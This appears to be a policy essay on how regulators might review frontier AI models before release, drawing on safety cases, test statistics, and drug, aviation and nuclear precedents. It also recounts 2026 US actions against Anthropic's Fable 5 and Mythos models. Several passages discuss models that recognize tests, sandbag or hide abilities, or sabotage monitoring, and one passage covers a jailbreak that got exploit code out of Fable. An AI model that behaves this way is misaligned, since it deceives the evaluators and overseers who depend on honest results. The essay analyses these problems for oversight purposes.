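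The same team worries that AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody at the company understands. It proposes that whoever makes the decision should also write a statement of how well they understand the case, listing what they do not understand. The decision-maker would have to show they can explain the case, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise it. The team has devised tests for this but has not yet tried them on anyone.

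Anthropic publishes its arguments as risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning too weak in several places. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to reveal a misbehaving model.

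METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises two further objections. Anthropic had considered the danger of AI taking over research completely, and METR replied that AI might greatly speed up research before then. METR also questioned Anthropic's use of a survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. These are good objections because Anthropic can tell what would answer them. METR wrote this version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, much as a regulator checks a response to its questions, but unlike a regulator it had no power to delay anything in the meantime.

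### One objection written out

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to propose a standard form for recording a doubt. In one example, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that the sensors would make up for one another's mistakes, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse. The form records where the problem appeared, how serious it is, and a partial fix that some of the drones cannot use. The doubt stays open, and the form also records the risk that remains after the fix.

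A similar form would suit a frontier model. In the Heron example, the agency's testers made 5,000 attempts to get help with a break-in, and all failed. Suppose a reviewer then examines how the testers made those attempts and opens a third issue paper.

| Part | The objection |
|---|---|
| Claim disputed | With its safeguards on, Heron gives useful help with a break-in in no more than 1 of every 1,000 attempts. |
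| Reason for doubt | The testers wrote only 50 scripts and ran each one 100 times. Every script was in English and ended within ten messages. |
| Evidence missing | Results from a wide range of separately written attacks, including long conversations, other languages, and customers' own tools connected to Heron. |
| Severity | Blocks release. Does not block further testing. |
| What would close it | No useful help in 3,000 attempts, each from a different script, by testers who do not work for Larkfield. The certification plan fixes the mix of attacks beforehand. |
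| If Heron fails | The objection stays open. Larkfield changes the safeguards or restricts the deployment, and the testers start again with new scripts. |
| Residual risk | Methods of attack that no tester thought of. The board accepts this risk until the next periodic test, provided that Larkfield monitors for break-in attempts and reports them. |

The reviewer has a strong point about the repeated scripts. If Heron nearly always responds to a given script the same way, the 5,000 attempts provide little more information than 50 would. Fifty attempts without a success exclude only rates above about 6 percent, which is 60 times the limit.

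A worse reviewer might have written, "We are not confident that Heron is robust against misuse." This objection identifies no claim and specifies no evidence that would close it. Larkfield could run another 3,000 or 30,000 attempts, and the reviewer could still repeat it. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the safety literature that amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work."

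However, nobody can yet describe some of the most worrying harms from frontier models well, and a reviewer who must fill in every line of the form may keep quiet about them. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers record a vague doubt at any time, as Bloomfield and colleagues do, but to give them a deadline for making it specific before it can hold up a release.

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking," in which a developer fills its list of objections with minor doubts that it can easily resolve and leaves out the serious ones. A long list of closed objections therefore doesn't prove that the review was thorough. The reviewers should write some of the objections themselves.

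### What a passed test is worth

Passing the agreed test closes the objection, but a flawed model can still pass by luck or because the test is poor. How often that happens depends on how common the flaw is and how good the test is. Suppose 1,000 models come up for review, 200 of them have a certain dangerous flaw, and the test clears 95 percent of the sound ones.

| Result | Test catches 90% of flawed models | Test catches 60% of flawed models |
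|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Flawed models that pass | 20 | 80 |
| Share of passing models that are flawed | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Sound models stopped by mistake | 40 | 40 |

Even the better test passes one flawed model for every 38 sound ones. It would also lead to unwarranted objections against 40 sound models, which is a reason to let applicants answer an objection with further evidence. The share of models that have the flaw before testing matters as much as the test. If half of all models had the flaw, 9.5 percent of those that passed the better test would be flawed.

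Bloomfield and Rushby's advice about opposite claims fits these numbers. A sound model passes the better test 95 percent of the time and a flawed one 10 percent of the time, so a sound model is 9.5 times as likely to pass. With the weaker test, it is only about 2.4 times as likely.

Repeated submissions can make even a good test unreliable. If a flawed model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck each time, submitting it five times unchanged gives it a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. Larkfield therefore has to change something before it resubmits, and the testers need new scripts.

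All of these figures make real tests look better than they are, because they assume that the share of flawed models a test catches is known. Nobody knows that share for frontier models. To measure it, researchers would need a large collection of models already known to be flawed in the relevant way.

Tests also overlap in what they catch. If two unrelated tests each caught 90 percent of flawed models, only 2 of the 200 flawed models would pass both. If the second test is a variation on the first, the same 20 may pass both, in which case the second test adds almost nothing. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case complained that its stealth tests were less independent than one would assume from their number.

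Testing conditions differ from real use as well. Customers connect a model to new tools, give it a long memory, and leave it running for days. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and other software, with which it could do much more.

The most troubling problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that frontier models could sometimes tell when they were being tested, and the evaluators treated this as a reason to trust good results less. Suppose that half of the 200 flawed models recognize the better test and behave perfectly during it. The test then catches only 90 of the 200, and 12.6 percent of the models that pass are flawed. More attempts would not help, because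 the models that recognize the test would pass every time.

Evaluations are better at raising objections than at closing them, because a bad result is much more informative than a good one. If Heron helps with a break-in during a realistic test, Larkfield has a definite fault to fix, whatever the weaknesses of the test.

### Could any evidence settle an objection about loss of control?

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. It is the hardest objection to close, because a model capable of causing it might also be able to look harmless to its testers.

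Barrett, Fox and their colleagues distinguish three ways to argue that a system is safe. A developer can claim that the system is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. DeepMind argued from inability in its case for Gemini. This approach is appealing because it doesn't require knowing a model's goals. Whatever those goals are, a model that cannot carry out a long plan unnoticed will not take over. Defenders can also fairly say that no regulator demands certainty. Agencies routinely act on conclusions like Anthropic's, that the risk is very low but not negligible.

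Drawing on experience from other safety-critical industries, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that behavioral tests alone cannot support such a high-stakes decision when nobody can see how the system works inside. They would also want evidence about how the company develops and supervises its models. They point out that the argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities will stop holding once models gain them. Developers are working to build those abilities, because a model that is aware of its own situation is more useful.

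Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that humanity would get no second try. If they are right, good results from today's models are weak evidence about a far more capable successor. The team behind the robot-company case also tried its method on this argument. It found that where uncertainty is this high, people have to rely more on theory than on direct measurement, and that the theory also needs factual support. It added that recognizing an inability to understand very advanced AI may itself be useful. A reviewer could object on this basis that nobody can explain why the system would stay under human control.

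Much of the dispute depends on how capable the model is. The book's argument concerns superintelligence, so it gives a reviewer little reason to refuse a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the developers' argument gets weaker with each generation, and the test scores may not show this, because a model that hides an ability well will score as low as one that lacks it.

Evidence about safeguards depends less on the model's honesty. Testers can act as a hostile model, or instruct a real one to misbehave, and try to sabotage the company's systems while its usual monitoring is running. If the monitoring catches all of 300 independent attempts, the reviewers can exclude a miss rate above 1 percent for attacks of that kind. But the attackers have to be at least as good at sabotage as the model they stand in for, which will be hard to arrange once models are better at it than people.

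Current evidence might therefore close a narrow objection, such as the objection that Heron could switch off the monitoring of Larkfield's code during six months as a programming assistant. It cannot close the general objection that Heron, or a successor it helps to build, might escape human control. A regulator would have to decide in advance how to treat the general objection. It could record the danger as a residual risk and approve models whose risk it cannot measure. Or it could refuse them because it has too little information to decide, which was one of the grounds Congress gave the government in 1938 for refusing drugs. If it refused them, developers would have no way to close the objection until someone found a better kind of evidence.

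## Who reviews, by what deadline, and who can appeal

So much depends on judgment that the choice of reviewer matters. Reviewers may hesitate to object if they rely on the developer for access or income, and they may be unable to object if they run out of time.

### Four kinds of reviewer

The recent American proposals rely on agency staff, expert boards, accredited private firms, and evaluators stationed inside the company.

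| Reviewer | Access needed | Who pays | What protects independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | The model with and without its safeguards, full test records, classified data for some tests | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Job protection; limits on moving to and from industry |
| Expert board | The staff's findings, the developer's reply, and the right to ask for more tests | The agency | Disclosure of financial interests; published votes |
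| Accredited private verifier | The same as agency staff, under contract | The developer, ideally through a fund that the regulator runs | Assignment by the regulator; rotation; a cap on income from one client |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily access to staff, internal systems and unreleased models | The government, or a levy on developers | An outside employer; rotation between companies |

All reviewers need to see more than a model's final answers. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out that an AI agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way. A reviewer has to read the record of every step to find that mistake. Developers can currently limit what independent evaluators see, or stop working with them.

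Agency staff can combine test results with classified intelligence, for example about biological weapons. Khan, who wrote a clause-by-clause critique of OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), thinks government review may be the quickest to set up and the hardest for industry to capture while only about five companies build frontier models. But the government would have to hire people whom those companies can pay far more.

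Salvador's plan gives the decision to a board. A board can use specialists who would never take a full-time government job, though many will have worked for a developer. It also needs real authority. In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether one trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as primary evidence that it worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, citing its effect on brain plaques, and three members of the advisory committee resigned.

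Private verifiers can expand as the number of models grows, but they have a reason to be lenient if the companies they review choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the firms that measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their factories polluted less. A lenient AI verifier would be harder to catch, because a model's dangers are harder to measure than pollution.

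*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has similar safeguards. Developers' fees would go through a fund that the regulator runs, verifiers would rotate, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That cap would be awkward to set, because a verifier that works equally for five developers and nobody else gets 20 percent of its revenue from each, and any cap below that would force it to find other customers.

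Evaluators inside a company can notice problems before anyone writes a formal report, including problems with models that only employees use. Amodei's November proposal includes such evaluators, and ARI wants a standing government team like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. But people who work beside a company every day may come to share its outlook. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and Beim found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. Rotating evaluators reduces this danger, but each new team then has to learn the company's systems.

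### Delegated review and the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the applicant's own employees do part of the regulator's work. The FAA authorizes Boeing engineers to check designs on its behalf, while Boeing still pays and manages them. This arrangement can fail, as it did with the 737 MAX.

MCAS, the flight control software behind both crashes, took its readings from only one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In the first crash, a faulty sensor caused the software to push the nose down more than 20 times, according to the *Final Committee Report* written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff.

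Boeing had evidence that MCAS was dangerous. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the software, and called the situation "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing withheld this result from the FAA, and that in several cases the authorized engineers failed to tell the FAA about possible safety problems. In 2016 one of these engineers raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensors, Business Jet Traveler reported, but the concerns neither reached the FAA nor led to an adequate design change.

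FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general's finding is more worrying for AI, because a regulator could receive every document it asked for and still not understand the model.

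Delegation does not always end this way. Flying became much safer over the two decades before the crashes, while manufacturers' employees did much of the checking. Boeing's particular weakness was that a concern could stop at a company manager. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and banned them from interfering with the authorized engineers.

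An AI developer's staff could reasonably run tests for a regulator if they had to report serious concerns to it directly and the law protected them when they did, but they should not decide whether to close an objection. The FAA already bars company employees from approving issue papers, but that rule only helps when someone outside the company knows the issue exists.

### When the regulator says nothing

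Under the 1938 drug law, an application was deemed approved if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, and each resubmission started another 60 days. The drug was still off the American market when doctors abroad linked it to birth defects late in 1961, but only because Kelsey had objected before each deadline.

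The 1962 amendments replaced deemed approval with positive approval. The FDA has 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing on whether to approve it. If the FDA does neither, the company still may not sell the drug.

This protected patients when the agency was overloaded, but it left applicants open to long delays. By 1980 the median review took more than five times the statutory period. A company can ask a court to order an overdue decision, but it may not want to sue the agency whose approval it needs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for targets on review times.

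Frontier models could strain either default. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and an agency can review 12. Under deemed approval, eight models a year reach the public without a finished review. Under positive approval, eight models are waiting after the first year, and the next one submitted waits eight months for its review to begin. After two years the wait is 16 months, by which time the model is probably obsolete.

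The default also affects whether developers want the agency to be well staffed. They have a reason to lobby for more reviewers under positive approval, but a careless developer benefits from a shortage under deemed approval and could worsen it by submitting several models at once.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension when the agency misses its deadline. A law could also set the default according to risk. For example, a cheaper version of an approved model might go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, while a model much stronger than any before it would need a signed decision. That seems better than a single default, although developers would then argue about which category their models belong in.

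### Two frameworks from 2026

OpenAI proposes requiring a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

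This design requires testing but has no approval gate. Khan objects that neither publishing the findings nor suing the developer afterwards can undo a catastrophe, and that the system would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan also sees legitimate value in avoiding a single government censor between a company and the public.

Under OpenAI's plan, a missed deadline does less harm than it would at a true gate, because even a finished evaluation could not stop a release. The main loss is information, much of which the plan could preserve by requiring CAISI to finish a late evaluation after release and publish the results.

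ARI's plan gives the government much more power. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each must write a safety framework that meets federal standards and covers internal use as well as release. Examiners then assess whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The government may let private verifiers help check compliance, but it always judges the framework's quality itself.

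The verifiers would come in gradually:

1. At first, government examiners do all the work.
2. Once enough accredited verifiers exist for a particular kind of risk, the developer chooses one to examine it alongside the government.
3. Later, two verifiers examine each risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The government would still do some examinations at every stage so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the verifiers' work. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review. Suppose the verifier that Larkfield chose finds no useful help with break-ins in 3,000 attempts on Heron, while the assigned verifier finds nine cases. The regulator would then know to investigate the break-in results, which it would not have learned from the first report alone.

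ARI does not require permission for each model. But if the government and a developer disagree about whether a precaution is adequate, further development or deployment has to stop until they resolve the dispute. ARI sets no deadline for resolving it, so a regulator could keep a model off the market by continuing to disagree.

An emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government does, the order stays in force while the court considers the request, but lapses if the court has not ruled by a fixed deadline. To uphold the order, the court needs substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. The plan would be more balanced if ordinary disputes had a time limit too.

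### Rules for honest objections

A reviewer who can stop a valuable product can abuse that power, through excessive caution or under pressure from a minister or a rival company. Written reasons as specific as those in Heron's third issue paper are the basic protection, and they give an appeal body something to judge.

The law should also limit the grounds for objecting to a release. Amodei's framework from June would let the government block a release only for the four dangers it lists. An official who disliked a chatbot's political answers could not object on that basis. Limited grounds leave some harms uncovered, and Congress would have to add grounds as people discovered new harms.

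Once the reviewer has accepted a stage, a new objection to it should require new evidence. A newly discovered way around Heron's safeguards would qualify, but a reviewer's second thoughts about a test plan the agency approved months earlier would not. The FDA accepts a similar limit when it agrees on the design of a final drug trial. A separate emergency power can deal with a grave danger that the reviewer should have noticed earlier.

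Managers will sometimes be right to overrule their experts, but they should have to do it on the record. At the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, any employee can file a formal "differing professional opinion," which a panel reviews. If the FAA's leaders had received a similar record of every dispute over the 737 MAX, they could not easily have overlooked how often managers sided with Boeing.

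Appeals are harder to design for AI than for drugs. A company whose drug the FDA refuses to approve can go to a federal appeals court, which accepts the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Judges can therefore check the procedure and the reasoning without expertise in pharmacology. But such a case can take so long that a frontier model would no longer be at the frontier when the court ruled.

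A specialist panel could be faster. The NRC's licensing boards usually combine one lawyer with two technical experts. An AI panel with similar members could repeat a disputed test itself and rule within, say, 30 days. The hold should normally stay in force during the appeal, because a developer that released its model's weights could not take them back if it lost.

The panel would also need a way to handle secrets. Much of the evidence would come from the developer's own model, so the developer could see it. The agency might still want to hide its private tests, or intelligence about who is trying to steal the weights. American and British law offer partial solutions:

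- In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond.
- British courts can appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally cannot discuss that evidence with the party, which makes it hard to rebut.

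For AI, the special advocate would need a technical adviser with the same clearance. Without one, a weak test could survive an appeal because nobody on the developer's side understood what was wrong with it.

Outsiders may also want to challenge a decision to approve a model. ARI's plan lets whistleblowers prompt an examination but gives the public no appeal against a lenient regulator. Opponents of nuclear plants have a right to request hearings, which can expose faults but also cause long delays.

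### Staff and money in Washington and London

CAISI is too small to carry out most of these plans. The government has renamed it CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its testing as based on voluntary agreements with developers. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts that year's funding at about $15 million by counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

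If CAISI spent its whole $10 million budget reviewing 20 models a year, it would have $500,000 for each. A House bill would raise the budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. Khan expects most of the strain to come from hiring experts and building secure computing facilities for classified work, because running a finished model for tests is comparatively cheap.

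Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before release. Transformer estimates that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The institute has no power to stop a release either. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider a law requiring testing before deployment if it needed one, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Britain has more of the staff a gate would need, but most of the companies it would control are American.

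### Capture by industry or politicians

A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of those it should oversee. The House committee concluded that this had happened to the FAA with Boeing. Khan thinks AI regulators are most likely to be captured through the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the developers and to use measurements they supply. If the companies shape the test for dangerous self-improvement, they also influence which models count as dangerous, regardless of how the law is written.

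Supporters of involving the companies reply that a regulator would write worse tests without them, because the companies have most of the expertise. Khan accepts this but wants the regulator to publish its methods, have independent researchers check them, and keep the final say. Hiring raises a similar problem. Rules that bar reviewers from decisions about a former employer, or make them wait before joining a company they have reviewed, protect independence but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

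Political control may be the more immediate danger in the United States. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. By November CAISI still had no permanent leader, and officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

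Critics of the plan to move CAISI closer to the president fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters answer that the move could bring CAISI more attention and money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the planned move. The supporters' point about influence is reasonable, because neither the government nor the developers currently have to act on CAISI's findings.

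Giving CAISI the power to block releases would solve that problem, but a president could then use that power to punish one company or protect another. The pending House bill would make CAISI harder to abolish by writing its role into law, but a president could still choose a compliant director. A legal duty to publish each assessment, with only dangerous details and trade secrets removed, would at least let Congress and outside researchers compare the reviewers' findings with the director's decision.

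## Government review of frontier models in practice

No American law requires official approval for a frontier model, but in 2026 the US government twice kept Anthropic from distributing its most capable models, first with an informal refusal in the spring and then with export controls in June. These actions can be compared with a clinical hold or a reactor assessment on four points: whether the reviewer wrote the objection down, and whether the developer could know the grounds beforehand, tell what would close the objection, and appeal.

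### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. An early version had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It shared a version with selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their systems first.

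Later that month Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An anonymous official cited concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

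Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal say in the matter and noted that nobody knew what would have happened if Anthropic had gone ahead. The policy analyst Neil Chilson saw little harm in this one refusal but worried about the precedent, because informal decisions favor companies with good connections. By early June Anthropic had enlarged Glasswing, apparently without anyone saying publicly what had changed.

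On 5 May, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. None of the five companies needed CAISI's permission to release a model.

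### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. One draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days. It has three parts:

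1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model," based on classified tests of its hacking ability.
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It gives reviewers no power to object and no procedure to follow if a model worries them, so a developer cannot formally fail the review. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so if officials press a developer to wait, the developer cannot use the order to contest the request.

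The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

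At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

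The department had used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

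The letter was a written order but contained no usable objection. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the ban covered foreigners from every country, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

Anthropic learned of the more specific concern only by word of mouth. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

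David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as a grave danger that could help make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

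If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding gave attackers almost nothing new. It could still have been a warning that someone would soon find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. No tester had found one for Fable, though Anthropic expected universal jailbreaks to appear eventually.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays another reason, which an official gave Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could not have closed that objection by changing Fable, because the government had to do the work.

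### How the controls ended

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 12 questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the concern and a chance to fix the problem before the order. They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction and who would decide. The FDA has to answer much of this in its hold letters.

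Meanwhile, Anthropic held daily talks with the government and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes those requests to an older model, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the 99 percent figure is based on, which a reviewer would need to know to judge it.

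CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier fixed the reported fault, but if the testers also considered the old safeguards strong, it is hard to tell what closed the objection.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a promise to work with the government on standards and releases. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026),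 and left Fable 5 under the ban. The approval was conditional, but it did not specify what still prevented Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to users.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. A license was "no longer required" for either, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks," as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. In export control, diversion is when a product reaches people who are not supposed to have it.

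Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but some control over Mythos 5 continued after the order ended. That model came back only for a set of American organizations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about readmitting its other partners.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for grading jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If both sides had already accepted such a scale, they could have argued about the grade of the Amazon finding instead of whether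 it mattered.

The whole episode took 18 days, compared with at least 32 days for the FDA's clinical holds in fiscal 2013. But the FDA usually puts a trial on hold before anyone has taken the drug, while the Commerce Department cut off access to a product that people and companies already relied on.

### A review framework the public cannot read

By 3 August the administration had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House showed it to companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

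The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarizes a few details leaked to Axios. The review covers only closed models, so models with downloadable weights are exempt. The developer hosts the new model in a secure environment, and its employees face limits on using it during the 30-day review. If these details are accurate, the framework restricts internal use, which the text of the June order does not mention. The exemption for open weights is harder to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

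Smaller laboratories complained that they did not know which models the framework covered (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The White House left most open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text made public (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. In September the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

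The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also asked whether a company that joins may still share its models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which needs the same early access.

The test questions should stay secret because developers could train for them and attackers might get ideas from them. Neither reason applies to the rest of the framework, so the government could publish who is covered, what counts as a concern, how long a review lasts and who makes the decision.

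### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next federal step put the checking inside the companies. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

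- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

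Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duties, although the signatories agreed that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this approach as a move away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June.

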